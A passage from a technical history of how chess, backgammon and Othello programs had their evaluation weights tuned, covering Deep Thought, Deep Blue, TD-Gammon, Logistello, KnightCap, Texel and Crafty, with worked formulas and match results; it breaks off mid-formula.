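Training on results doesn't guarantee accurate values either. Tesauro's later program TD-Gammon learned from the results of games against itself, and its estimates of the expected result were often off by a tenth of the stake or more. Choosing between good moves usually required much finer distinctions, yet TD-Gammon still chose well. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) explained that the positions being compared look so alike that the network makes nearly the same error on all of them, so the errors cancel.

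Evaluation errors don't cancel when the program has to decide whether to accept a double. Jay reports in *the neural net backgammon programs* that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in certain types of position, which the backgammon expert Kit Woolsey confirmed. It had underestimated its chance of losing a gammon, a defeat that costs twice the stake.

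## Deep Thought and Deep Blue: fitting chess weights to grandmaster moves, 1988 to 1997

Tesauro's backgammon networks only had to rank the positions a player could reach in one turn, but a chess program has to score leaf positions many plies ahead. In 1988, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University fitted a chess evaluation function to grandmasters' moves, using positions that a search had reached. That year their machine, Deep Thought, became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

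One of the students, Andreas Nowatzyk, wrote the tuning program in the spring of 1988. *Eval Tuning in Deep Thought* (Nowatzyk, 2000) describes the faults that appeared and how he tried to correct them. He wrote the account from memory 12 years later and warned readers to expect some errors and omissions.

### Turning games into equations

Deep Thought's evaluation function was a weighted sum of roughly 100 features:

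E(P) = A₁F₁(P) + A₂F₂(P) + A₃F₃(P) + …

Here F₁(P) is the value of the first feature in position P, such as White's pawns minus Black's, and A₁ is its weight. The machine calculated all of the nearly 40,000 numbers in its hardware tables from these 100 or so weights. Murray Campbell, a team member who had once played competitive chess, guessed the initial weights.

If the team had known the true values of enough positions, it could have found the weights by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. For a weighted sum, this gives one linear equation per weight, which a computer can solve directly. Nobody knew the true values, so Nowatzyk started with the scores Deep Thought already gave. Fitting the function to its own scores returned the weights he had put in, which at least showed that the mathematics was right. To improve the weights, he had to move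 those scores toward the grandmasters' choices.

The procedure had five steps:

1. Take 868 grandmaster games, and drop the loser's moves and the first few opening moves.
2. In each remaining position, search every legal move 3 plies deep, then follow captures until the position is quiet.
3. For each move, find the leaf at the end of the best line and record its features instead of its score.
4. Give each move a target, which is its current score with a small bonus if the grandmaster played it and a small penalty if not.
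5. Find the weights that bring the scores closest to their targets, then go back to step 3 with the new weights.

Recording the features lets the program treat the weights as unknowns. If the best line after a move ends with White a pawn ahead but with an exposed king, the program records those two features. The move's score is then one pawn weight minus one exposed-king penalty, and least squares can solve for them. New weights may make a different line best, so the program has to repeat the process.

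The program measured each score as a change from the position before the move, assuming that the winner's move should gain more than the alternatives. This was a form of comparison training that compared leaf positions instead of sibling positions.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives slightly higher figures, about 900 games and 120 weights. It also describes a slower method, hill climbing. The program changed one weight, searched every position in the database five or six plies deep, and counted how often it chose the grandmaster's move. If the count rose, it changed the weight again in the same direction. Tuning every weight this way would have taken years, so the team used hill climbing only in a few difficult cases. Nowatzyk's method adjusted all the weights together and took a few days.

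### Inflated scores

Nowatzyk's first version gave the grandmaster's move a bonus and left the other targets alone. This made the scores of all the moves rise.

Suppose a position has 21 legal moves and the bonus is 20 points, where a pawn is worth 128. The other 20 moves have their current scores as targets. If the new weights add *c* points to every move, the total squared error is

(20 − *c*)² + 20*c*²

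which is smallest when *c* = 20/21, or about 0.95. The fit can therefore reduce its error by making all 21 moves look a little better, which says nothing about which of them is best. Each further round can do the same again.

Nowatzyk's correction was to divide the bonus by the number of rejected moves and subtract the result from each of their targets. Here each rejected move loses 20/20 = 1 point, so the changes add up to zero. The error becomes

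(20 − *c*)² + 20(1 + *c*)²

which is smallest when *c* = 0. Raising every score no longer helps, and the fit can only gain by separating the grandmaster's move from the rest.

### Large errors and tactics

At first every correction was the same size. Nowatzyk then made the size depend on how badly Deep Thought had misjudged the position, and the team debated the formula at length. A linear formula corrects a 50-point error ten times as strongly as a 5-point error, a quadratic formula 100 times as strongly, and a square-root formula about three times as strongly.

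The program also offered a reciprocal formula, which corrects the larger error only a tenth as strongly. The idea was that adjusting the weights can probably fix a small error, while a large one probably comes from a concept that the function lacks. Forcing the weights to make up for the missing concept would spoil the scores of other positions, as can happen when a program fits its weights to sacrifices. No formula was best for everything, and the team chose among them largely by trial and error, depending on which weights it was tuning.

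Nowatzyk also tried counting the moves that Deep Thought ranked above the grandmaster's and making the correction stronger when there were more of them. He warned that these counts needed "a large grain of salt" because a 3-ply search can't reliably separate a position's lasting features from its immediate tactics.

For the same reason, the program ignored any move that changed the score by more than 64 points, or half a pawn. The assumption was that such a large change came from something the evaluation function couldn't be expected to recognize, such as an exchange of pieces the search had not finished.

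This rule can also discard useful evidence. The function *g* from the invented chess example has no penalty for an exposed king, so if White can win a pawn by exposing its king, *g* scores the result at +128 points. A grandmaster who refuses the pawn provides evidence that the penalty should be higher, but the program would discard this comparison as tactical. It could learn from such refusals only once the penalty was already at least half a pawn.

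### A shrinking range

After these changes, Deep Thought matched more grandmaster moves and played somewhat better. Nowatzyk judged its play mostly by tournaments in which versions of the program played each other from a variety of starting positions. But the evaluation function's scores for good and bad moves also moved closer together, and the program became more erratic.

To see why this could happen, suppose three moves score 40, 10 and −20 points before tuning, and 12, 10 and 8 afterward. The order is the same, so move agreement is unchanged. But if an error adds 5 points to the second move's score, the function chooses the wrong move after tuning but not before.

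Nowatzyk noted that the program had balanced the positional weights, which cover everything except material, so that a gain in one feature tended to offset a loss in another. It had not simply reduced them all. He added a term that encouraged a certain variance, or spread, in the scores.

### Too few examples of rare features

Nowatzyk concluded that 868 games were not really enough to tune this many weights. If the winner made about 30 moves after the opening in each game, the database would have held about 26,000 positions. That is plenty for a feature such as the number of knights, but a feature that appeared in only a few games could pick up a wrong weight from whatever else happened in them. The team found it better to tune only some of the weights at a time and leave the rarely used ones alone.

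Late in the project, the program also began tuning whole tables. One table gave the bonus for advancing a pawn, which until then had risen in a straight line. After tuning, it rose more steeply near the centre of the board and flattened toward the far end. Campbell recognized in these curves some known chess principles that nobody had put into Deep Thought. But the curves had only a minor effect on play, and the team lacked the computing time to explore them much further.

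The automatic fit also let Nowatzyk's team show that its weights came from a database of games. The team wanted to avoid any suspicion of having copied from Hitech, a rival machine that was Carnegie Mellon's officially funded chess project.

### More agreement without better play

The early version of the program worked as Nowatzyk had designed it, adjusting the weights until the number of matches with grandmaster moves stopped rising, but this "did not really yield better play". Nowatzyk concluded that agreeing with grandmasters was not really the same as playing better. In their 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues had acknowledged that it was arbitrary to define the best weights as the ones that matched the most master moves.

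The difference was clearer in the later versions. Agreement with the grandmasters' moves usually peaked after 20 to 30 rounds of fitting, but the program usually played best with the weights from 10 to 15 rounds. Further rounds increased agreement but made the program play worse.

Overfitting may explain part of this. In the later rounds, the program may have been fitting accidents of those 868 games, in which case agreement on fresh games would also have stopped rising earlier. But the grandmasters also had reasons for their moves that a 3-ply search and 100 features could not represent. The program could match those moves only by distorting weights that were right for other positions, and this distortion could raise agreement on fresh games too. A test on fresh games would have caught the overfitting but not necessarily the distortion, and only matches would have caught both. The chess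 program Crafty's match scores also fell when researchers tuned it to human judgements in the 2000s.

Nowatzyk gave no match scores for any of this, so it is hard to know how much the extra rounds weakened the program. Deep Thought's tournament results don't help, because much of its strength came from searching about 750,000 positions per second. Nowatzyk also had hundreds of sets of weights and did not know which ones the machine had used in which games. Hsu and colleagues judged the tuned function about as good as the hand-tuned ones in Hitech and Cray Blitz, another leading program, but still behind those of the best commercial machines, whose makers had spent many years on their evaluation functions.

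### Why deeper searches gave better weights

In games, Deep Thought searched at least nine plies ahead. The tuning program searched only three because deeper searches took too much computing time. Its searches covered every line, so the stored results stayed usable when the weights changed. With about 38 legal moves in a typical position, a full 3-ply search has about 55,000 leaves, and a fourth ply raises that to more than two million.

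The team noticed that deeper searches during tuning led to better weights. This was somewhat unexpected, because an evaluation function is supposed to judge a position without looking ahead. Nowatzyk suggested that positions several moves apart differ in more features, so comparing them gives more information about the features' relative weights. For example, the tuning had given the team a better idea of the pieces' relative values and how they changed as material left the board.

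Suppose White can put a rook on an open file, but Black can then break up the pawns in front of White's king. The grandmaster sees this and makes a quiet defensive move instead. The positions immediately after these two moves differ only in where the rook stands. A program that compares them can match the grandmaster's choice only by reducing the bonus for an open file, even if that bonus was right.

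After three plies, the line with the rook move also leaves the king exposed. The program can now fit the grandmaster's choice by raising the exposed-king penalty. Other games in which a grandmaster put a rook on an open file without endangering the king will keep the open-file bonus from falling. Searching deeper therefore adds evidence about features that a single move can't change.

It also makes the training positions more like the ones the function will score in play. Much later, a group led by Jonathan Schaeffer trained the checkers program Chinook by a different method. Gomboc and colleagues report that the group got the best results when the search effort in training equalled that in play. The shogi program Bonanza also used search in its training, on a far larger scale than Deep Thought.

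### Two tests of the method

Thomas Anantharaman, who had helped to build Deep Thought, later fitted the evaluation function of a software version of the program to master-level games, again by maximizing agreement with the masters' moves (Anantharaman, 1997). He then tested how well the tuned versions played in 500-game matches against a fixed opponent.

Tuning from scratch took about a week to reach 98% of the evaluation function's performance. Tuning from the best weights used until then made the program 34 rating points stronger. Tuning for agreement with experts could therefore replace most of the work of setting weights by hand, and it may have improved on the best existing set.

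A gain of 34 points raises a program's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 55%. A 500-game match measures a rating only to within roughly plus or minus 25 to 30 points, so some or even most of the gain could have been luck. If the gain was real, the starting point mattered as well as the target. A fit can get stuck at a local maximum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though a much better set exists. Weights that people had already refined may have started the search in a better region than it would otherwise have reached. Anantharaman investigated how far one could speed up the tuning without making it more likely to get stuck.

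These results are consistent with Nowatzyk's. A program with poor weights chooses many moves that no master would play, and correcting those choices improves both its agreement with masters and its play. Once the weights are good, the remaining disagreements are more often matters of taste or have causes that the features can't express, so removing them is less likely to help.

In 1990, Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried to make Deep Thought's approach work for the checkers program Chinook, but according to the Chess Programming Wiki, they never got results as good as with their hand-tuned weights. Those weights were hard to beat, since Chinook finished second to the world champion in that year's US championship. Checkers may also be a harder game for the method, but one failed attempt isn't enough to tell.

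### Deep Blue's hand-set weights

Part of the Deep Thought team moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990 and later built Deep Blue, which lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The team decided the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the 1997 rematch on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000.

Deep Thought's builders believed theirs was the only major program to tune its weights automatically. For Deep Blue, the team created and tuned the large majority of features and weights by hand (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). To keep the number of decisions manageable, they set rules for groups of related weights instead of choosing each weight separately.

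Some weights also changed during the search. Deep Blue scaled the value of king safety by the amount of material on the board, down to almost nothing when few pieces were left. This encouraged it to trade pieces when its own king was less safe than its opponent's.

Deep Blue used grandmasters' moves more directly in the opening. In positions from a database of 700,000 games, it gave bonuses or penalties to the moves that grandmasters had played. Their size depended on how often and how recently the move had been played, how strong the players were, how well they had scored with it, and whether commentators had praised or criticized it. A bonus could be as much as half a pawn. If a move had a bonus of 10 points, Deep Blue preferred it if its search rated the move no more than 10 points below the best alternative.

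These bonuses applied only to moves in the positions where the grandmasters had played them. A misleading game could spoil Deep Blue's choice in one position but could not change a weight used everywhere else. For the same reason, the database could not help Deep Blue in positions it did not contain.

The team did use automatic methods to examine the evaluation function in two cases. One tool looked for noisy features, whose choice of weight made relatively little difference. It adjusted selected weights by hill climbing and flagged the ones that never settled. The team suspected that these features were useful only in certain contexts, so no single weight suited them. They examined these features by hand and substantially changed several for the 1997 machine, including piece mobility, king safety and rooks on files. The tool could therefore reveal problems with a feature itself, unlike Nowatzyk's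 program, which could only look for a better weight.

### Pawn shelter

The other tool used comparison training on expert moves. Gerald Tesauro, who had developed the method for backgammon, applied it at IBM to Deep Blue's weights for pawn shelter, the protection that pawns give to the king behind them. The results showed that the hand-set weights were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the rematch. Tesauro later described the work in *Comparison Training of Chess Evaluation Functions* (2001).

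Unlike the exposed king in the three-position chess example, pawn shelter often changes in a single move, when a player pushes a pawn in front of the king. Players can make such a move at many points in a game but usually choose another. If masters leave these pawns alone even when the rest of the evaluation function favours pushing them, the shelter weights are probably too low.

Tesauro's task was also narrower than Nowatzyk's. Tesauro examined one group of related weights in a function that experts had already refined, whereas Nowatzyk had tried to fit nearly all of Deep Thought's weights to a few hundred games. A few unusual games are less likely to cause a consistent error across a whole group of weights than an odd value for one rare feature.

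The evidence that the change helped is limited. Campbell and colleagues wrote only that there was "some evidence" of improved play, and cited Tesauro's chapter. Gomboc and colleagues wrote more strongly that later analysis had demonstrated the importance of the change. Deep Blue's 3.5–2.5 win over Kasparov doesn't show whether the change helped, because six games are far too few to measure the effect of a few weights, and the team had also redesigned the chess chip, added many new features and increased the number of chips from 216 to 480.

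## Learning from results instead of choices: backgammon, Othello and chess, 1989 to 2014

Deep Thought's builders fitted their weights to grandmasters' moves, and Deep Blue's builders set most of theirs by hand. A game record also shows who won, a label that needs no expert judgement. Outcome training labels every position from a game that White won as good for White.

These labels are crude, since White may have been losing for 30 moves before Black blundered. But they carry some information about how good a position was.

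### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro trained his backgammon program Neurogammon on expert data, and its successor, TD-Gammon, on the results of games it played against itself. TD-Gammon's network started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides, so its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 to 60 in games between people.

After each move, the program adjusted its weights by temporal-difference learning, for which Tesauro gave this formula:

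w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Y(t) is the network's estimate of the outcome at move t, and w is its list of weights. ∇Y(k) measures how much a small change in each weight would change the estimate at move k. The constant α sets the size of the correction, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches.

If the estimate of White's chances rises from 0.50 to 0.60, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, the correction for the latest position has a multiplier of 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. The multiplier is 0.007 for the position before it and 0.0049 for the one before that. The network raises its estimates for all three positions, the latest one most. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1), which ties the estimates to winning. Samuel's checkers program had compared successive scores in a similar way, but without this final correction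 from the actual result.

After 200,000 games of self-play, a network with 40 hidden units and only a plain description of the board played about as well as Neurogammon, which used features Tesauro had designed by hand. When he gave the self-play networks the same features, they greatly surpassed Neurogammon. Tesauro's article gives no score for a direct match, but it reports results against some of the world's best players.

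| Version of TD-Gammon | Games | Net points lost | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

Bill Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that Berliner's BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against such opponents. The best earlier commercial program lost 0.66.

Tesauro's two programs differed in more than their labels. Self-play also supplied far more data than an expert could. According to Smith (1999), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, version 1.0 trained on 300,000 games and version 2.1 on 1.5 million. The later versions also searched two plies. Still, being able to generate data easily is itself an advantage of learning from results.

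Another advantage is that the program need not copy the experts' mistakes. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of making a valuable point on the next turn. A network trained to match experts in 1990 would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost pieces higher. It played out both options thousands of times with different dice rolls, and splitting did better. This wasn't an independent test, because TD-Gammon chose the moves in those games. But top players who tried the split had some notable tournament successes, and slotting virtually disappeared from tournaments.

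### Othello and a common scale

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any enemy discs they trap in a line. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Nobody can turn over a disc in a corner, so corners are very valuable.

Michael Buro wrote Logistello, the strongest Othello program of the 1990s. In *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, Buro (1995) noted that separate functions fitted to experts' moves, such as one for the opening and one for the endgame, have no common zero or scale. Tesauro's separate backgammon networks had the same problem.

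Buro fitted Logistello to results with logistic regression, which had not been used for games before. It estimates the probability of winning as

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

where s is a weighted sum of the position's features. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, but here it applies to the score of one position instead of the gap between two. That fixes the zero point. If a program added 1 to every score, it would predict that the player to move wins 73% of level positions, and the results would contradict it. A score of 1.1 means a 75% chance of winning in the opening and in the endgame alike.

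Results can also reveal the value of features that no single move changes, such as the exposed king in the three-position chess example, because players with exposed kings lose more often.

Logistello compared scores from different phases of the game, both in its search and when choosing openings, and Buro called this comparability a cornerstone of its strength. By 1995 the program had won 12 of 14 international tournaments. But Buro's experiments compared statistical methods for learning from results and didn't include a version fitted to expert moves.

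### Cleaning up the labels

The training data consisted of about 2.5 million positions from about 60,000 games that early versions of Logistello and another program, Rev, had played over two years. Buro labelled each position with the result of its game, but the labels were especially unreliable for early positions because a later mistake was more likely to change the result.

Buro reduced this noise by having the programs search for the true result from about 20 moves before the end. Newer versions also checked the old games from time to time and corrected obvious errors.

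The games also shared many positions, so Buro could combine their results. White might reach the same position in two games, losing one after a poor move and winning the other after a better one. Labelling each game separately would count the position once as a loss and once as a win. Buro joined the games into a tree and passed the results back by minimax, which counted the position as a win because one of White's moves had led to a win. The label no longer depended on a single game, though it could still be wrong if Black had missed a better defence.

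### More than a million weights

Game results are so easy to collect that Buro could fit far more weights than Samuel or Nowatzyk could. In *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* (1999), Buro described a version of Logistello with about 1.5 million weights, fitted to 11 million positions. Nearly all the weights came from about a dozen patterns, such as an edge of the board or a 3×3 corner. Each square is empty, black or white, so an eight-square edge has 3^8 = 6,561 possible arrangements. The program kept a separate weight for each arrangement in each of 13 stages of the game.

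Samuel's signature tables had used the same idea but had too little data. Buro had many more positions and left out arrangements that occurred too rarely. Fitting the weights took about 30 hours on a PC.

Othello also has a more detailed result than win or loss, the final difference in discs. When a function is fitted to this difference, a win by 40 discs counts for more than a win by two. Donald Mitchell fitted such a function in 1984, and Buro later recommended estimating the final score as an alternative to the probability of winning.

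Buro later estimated, in the survey *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (2000), that moving from the 1995 method to a large linear regression was worth as much as searching two plies deeper. In August 1997, Logistello beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 while running on an ordinary PC.

### KnightCap

Tesauro had doubted that self-play would work as well in games without dice. Dice force a program into varied positions, while a chess program playing itself may repeat nearly the same game and learn a strategy that works only against itself.

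In *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) avoided this problem by having their chess program, KnightCap, play people and other programs on the internet. KnightCap began with sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else. In three days and 308 games, its rating rose from about 1650, the level of an ordinary club player, to 2150, the level of a human master.

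KnightCap used temporal differences, but it adjusted the scores of the leaf positions its search reached instead of the positions on the board. When the researchers used the positions on the board, KnightCap's rating rose only about 200 points in 300 games. Training the function on the kind of position it would have to score helped, as it had in Deep Thought's tuning.

The researchers also ignored any rise in KnightCap's score from one move to the next unless the program had predicted the opponent's move. An unpredicted rise might only mean that the opponent had blundered, and KnightCap might have learned to rely on blunders. The researchers treated a fall in the score as evidence of an earlier misjudgement by the program.

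A version of KnightCap that trained on 600 games against itself scored only 11% against the version trained online. Smith objected that this was not a fair test of self-play, because KnightCap always chose its moves in the same way and so played very similar games. Smith's own chess program, which chose its moves partly at random during self-play, started with no knowledge of piece values and learned values that did at least as well in matches as the usual 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. This suggests that KnightCap's self-play lacked variety, although piece values are much easier to learn than KnightCap's thousands of positional weights.

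The gain of 500 points also looks less remarkable because KnightCap started with every positional weight at zero, so almost any sensible change would help. Its learned weights were perhaps only 50 to 100 points better than a set its programmers had chosen by hand. When the researchers started every weight, including those for the pieces, at the value of a pawn, the program gained only about 300 points in more than 1,000 games.

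### Texel's tuning method

Chess programmers widely adopted learning from results after 2014, when Peter Österlund explained how he had tuned his program Texel. The Chess Programming Wiki lists earlier uses of logistic regression in chess programs, including Gosu, Gaviota and Junior, but credits Texel with making it popular. Österlund posted his method in *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*, a forum discussion started by Tom Likens, and the wiki reprinted it as *Texel's Tuning Method* (Österlund, 2014).

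Österlund took 64,000 fast games that versions of Texel had already played against each other in testing. After he removed opening-book moves and positions where the program had found a forced mate, about 8.8 million positions remained. He then looked for the weights that minimized

E = average of (result − P)²

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−K·s/400))

The result is 1 if White won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if Black won. The score s is in hundredths of a pawn, and K is a constant that Österlund set to 1.13 to fit Texel's existing scale.

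If White is a pawn ahead, s = 100 and P = 0.66. The squared error is (1 − 0.66)² = 0.12 if White went on to win, 0.03 after a draw and 0.44 after a loss. For a group of similar positions, the value of P that minimizes the squared error is their average result, so a few lucky wins have little effect if the group is large enough.

The method adjusted about 400 weights at once and usually took less than six hours on a 16-core computer. Österlund checked each new set of weights in 32,000 games, and the gains added up to 99.6 Elo points. He did not know how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the poor quality of Texel's old weights.

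### How much noise is too much

All positions from one game share the same result. Texel's games supplied about 140 positions each, so the 8.8 million labels contain much less information than 8.8 million separate games would. Österlund thought 64,000 games were still plenty for 400 weights.

If a feature appears in 100 games and the true chance of winning is 50%, the observed share of wins will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 games, the typical error falls to about 0.5 points. A feature that appears in only a few dozen games can therefore get a very inaccurate weight, even when the whole collection is enormous.

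Unfinished exchanges also add noise. A program that learned from many positions in the middle of a queen trade would undervalue the queen. Österlund avoided this by following captures to the end before scoring the position. Miguel Ballicora, who had used a similar method for Gaviota, chose positions that were already quiet.

At first Österlund also removed positions where this score differed too much from the result of Texel's full search, because he expected them only to add noise. Putting them back gained 39.4 Elo points, the largest single improvement. Texel's evaluation function had to score such positions all the time in real games, so learning their average value was useful. Programmers still had no settled rule for choosing positions, as Zurichess' *Choosing positions for Texel's Tuning Method* acknowledged.

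More games don't correct every error. Texel learned a penalty of 1.28 pawns for a white queen on the square b7 in the middlegame. Österlund suspected that when a queen is there early in the game, it has usually just taken a pawn that the opponent is about to win back. The penalty was reasonable on average but wrong for a queen that had gone to b7 for another reason. With more games, Texel would only have estimated the same misleading average more precisely.

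### What expert games leave out

Games between experts contain a stronger version of this problem. Grandmasters seldom give up a queen unless they get something better in return, so the results can make losing a queen look like an advantage. Here are some invented counts, leaving out draws:

| Positions | Number | White won | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games, material level | 9,000 | 4,500 | 50% |
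| Grandmaster games, White a queen down | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Weaker players' games, White a queen down | 400 | 8 | 2% |

Suppose the function's only feature is whether White is a queen down. Logistic regression on the grandmaster games gives this feature a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = +2.2, so the program will favor moves that give its queen away. Adding the weaker players' games brings the total to 44 wins in 440 positions, or 10%. The weight becomes log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, and the program will favor moves that keep its queen.

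Adding a feature for an attack on the enemy king may not be enough. Suppose all 40 sacrifices came with such an attack, and White won 80% of the games in which it had an attack and material was level. The attack then gets a weight of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4, which leaves 2.2 − 1.4 = +0.8 for being a queen down. That weight should be negative, but it is still positive because grandmasters gave up their queens only for the strongest attacks, and the feature treats all attacks alike.

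Something similar may have happened in Texel's own games. Its tuned weights included a two-pawn bonus for a white king on b8, on Black's back row, in the middlegame. Österlund had not investigated the cause, but a program would rarely move its king across the board unless it was safe.

Experts' choices give some protection against this error. In most positions, a grandmaster rejects several moves that would lose the queen, and comparison training uses each as a bad example if it searches far enough ahead to see the capture. But Deep Thought's tuning program ignored moves that changed the score by more than half a pawn, which would have excluded most of these examples. The rejected moves also lead to positions only a short way from the expert's game. Neither the expert's move nor the game's result shows how to play a bad position that experts would never have reached.

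Even when the sign is right, expert games can make an important feature look minor. Buro noted that good players know which features matter and keep them balanced, so their games mostly provide information about the finer points. Strong Othello players rarely lose a corner for nothing, but the early programs that played Buro's training games sometimes did, and he thought he could not have estimated a corner's value properly without those mistakes. He also started the games from every possible seven-move opening, most of which gave one side an advantage.

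*Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2003) reports that Dap Hartmann (1989) used 62,965 positions from grandmaster tournaments and matches to measure how strongly different kinds of features influenced the result. Such data can show what separates winners from losers when both players are grandmasters, but not how much a feature would matter to a program that neglected it. This matters because a search examines many positions in which one side has neglected a feature.

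A program trained on weak players' games isn't necessarily weak. Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010), in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, trained four functions on the games of weak players from four rating groups, hoping to imitate each group's strength. The programs differed far less in strength than the players did.

But if the players are too weak, the results may not reflect what a position is worth. Österlund's example was the ending with king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which is a difficult win. If a program doesn't know how to win it, all its games with that ending will be drawn, and tuning will teach it that the ending is a draw. Other knowledge can grow with each round of play and tuning. A program that gives no bonus for having two bishops may still win more often with them, because they control many squares. Tuning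 then adds the bonus, the program learns to keep both bishops, and its next games may show that they are worth even more. When Österlund replaced the training positions with ones from Texel's most recent games, Texel gained another 12.8 Elo points.

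## Crafty tuned to human judgements, 2003 to 2005

Besides the moves and the result, published chess games often include a third kind of label, an annotator's judgement of who stands better. The annotator judges the position itself, so the label doesn't depend on a later blunder, and it can reflect features that no single move changes, such as an exposed king.

Dave Gomboc, Tony Marsland and Michael Buro used such verdicts to tune Crafty, a chess program by Robert Hyatt. They chose Crafty because it was the strongest program whose source code was readily available. They described their first experiments in *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, and Gomboc added another in his 2004 master's thesis.

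The human judgements came from *Chess Informant*, a series covering important games. The researchers collected 649,698 positions from games played between 1966 and 2002, each marked with one of seven symbols ranging from a decisive advantage for White, through equality, to a decisive advantage for Black. They left out positions marked "unclear" or "with compensation for the material" because chess writers use those symbols inconsistently. Excluding these positions also removed some of the best evidence on how much positional features are worth compared with material.

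### Comparing positions from different games

Tesauro's comparison training had used only sibling positions, so it did not establish how positions in different parts of the search compare. Gomboc, Marsland and Buro pointed out that a deep search often compares positions that are completely different in character. They therefore wanted a function that ordered all positions consistently, and they compared every position in their sample with every other, regardless of which games the positions came from.

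In the earlier backgammon example, functions A and B ranked all siblings identically but disagreed about whether White should move to P or Q. If an annotator judged a position after P as slightly better for White and one after Q as equal, that would be evidence for one function over the other.

Nobody knows how many pawns separate "slightly better" from "has the upper hand". The researchers didn't need that number because they used only the order of the verdicts.

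### Kendall's tau

To measure agreement, the researchers used a statistic called Kendall's tau. A pair of positions is concordant if Crafty and the annotators put the two in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tied pairs count only in tau's denominator. In the researchers' small example, 25 positions give 25 × 24/2 = 300 pairs, of which 162 are concordant, 83 discordant and 55 tied. Tau is (162 − 83)/300 = 0.263. Among the 245 untied pairs, Crafty agrees with the annotators on 162, a pairwise accuracy of 66%.

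Tau ranges from −1 to +1, but ties keep it from reaching either end. In the full *Chess Informant* collection, about 17% of pairs have the same verdict on both positions, so even perfect agreement would give a tau of only about 0.83.

The researchers first checked whether tau rose when Crafty searched deeper, since deeper searches are known to improve play. It rose at every step, from 0.21 at one ply to 0.64 at ten, equivalent to a rise in pairwise accuracy from 63% to 88%. They took this as evidence that tau directly measures the quality of decisions. However, the weights stayed the same throughout, so the test couldn't show whether changing them to raise tau would also improve play.

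### Recovering from bad weights

The researchers tuned 11 weights. Two were the values of the bishop and knight, three were bonuses for well-placed rooks, and six were scaling factors that each controlled a group of terms, such as all the scores for king safety.

The researchers used a random sample of 32,768 positions, which gives about 537 million pairs. Crafty scored each position by searching 16,384 positions that could follow from it. Scoring the positions without a search had not worked, and searches of 1,024 positions had given mixed results. Like Deep Thought's builders, they found that larger searches led to better weights.

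In each round, the program tried every weight slightly above and below its current value, usually by 1%, while holding the others fixed. It then moved each weight in the direction that raised tau. If tau was highest at the current value, the program fitted a parabola through the three points and moved the weight to its peak.

For the first experiment, all 11 weights started at 50, on a scale where a pawn is worth 100, so a bishop was worth half a pawn instead of three. The researchers then played versions from different rounds against the original Crafty, at five minutes per game. One set of 60 games started from 30 complex positions chosen by the grandmaster John Nunn. Another set of 400 started from 200 mostly quieter positions collected by the programmer Don Dailey.

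| Round | Score in 60 games | Score in 400 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| 300 | 56.7% | 51.0% |
| 400 | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 51.7% | 44.6% |
| 600 | 49.2% | 49.5% |

The starting weights had made Crafty roughly 500 to 650 Elo points weaker, and 300 rounds of tuning recovered all of that strength. Much of the recovery probably came from the bishop and knight values, which finished at 294 and 287, close to their defaults of 300. Tau rose from 0.269 to 0.391 over the 600 rounds, and the researchers attributed most of that gain to these two pieces.

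After round 300, the scores slipped. The researchers wondered whether they were seeing the same effect as Deep Thought's team, whose best weights came before agreement with grandmasters peaked.

### Higher agreement, worse play

The second experiment differed only in starting from Crafty's default weights, which Hyatt had set by hand over years of games. Tau rose from 0.419 to 0.513, equivalent to pairwise accuracy going from roughly 75% to 81%. The match scores, again over 60 games each, did not rise with tau.

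| Round | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 23 | 18 | 50.8% |
| 50 | 16 | 31 | 13 | 52.5% |
| 75 | 11 | 32 | 17 | 45.0% |
| 100 | 14 | 28 | 18 | 46.7% |
| 125 | 9 | 23 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 150 | 8 | 35 | 17 | 42.5% |

Both experiments used the same sample size and search effort, so their values of tau are roughly comparable. The weights from the first experiment reached a tau of at most about 0.39, below the default weights' 0.419, yet Crafty played about as well with them. It played worse with the weights that reached 0.513 than with either of the others. Reward models can show the same pattern, called over-optimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising after the quality of its responses has begun to fall.

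### How much could be luck

A score from 60 games is imprecise. Haworth, in *Self-Play* (2003), gives the variance of a single game's result as

s(1 − s) − d/4

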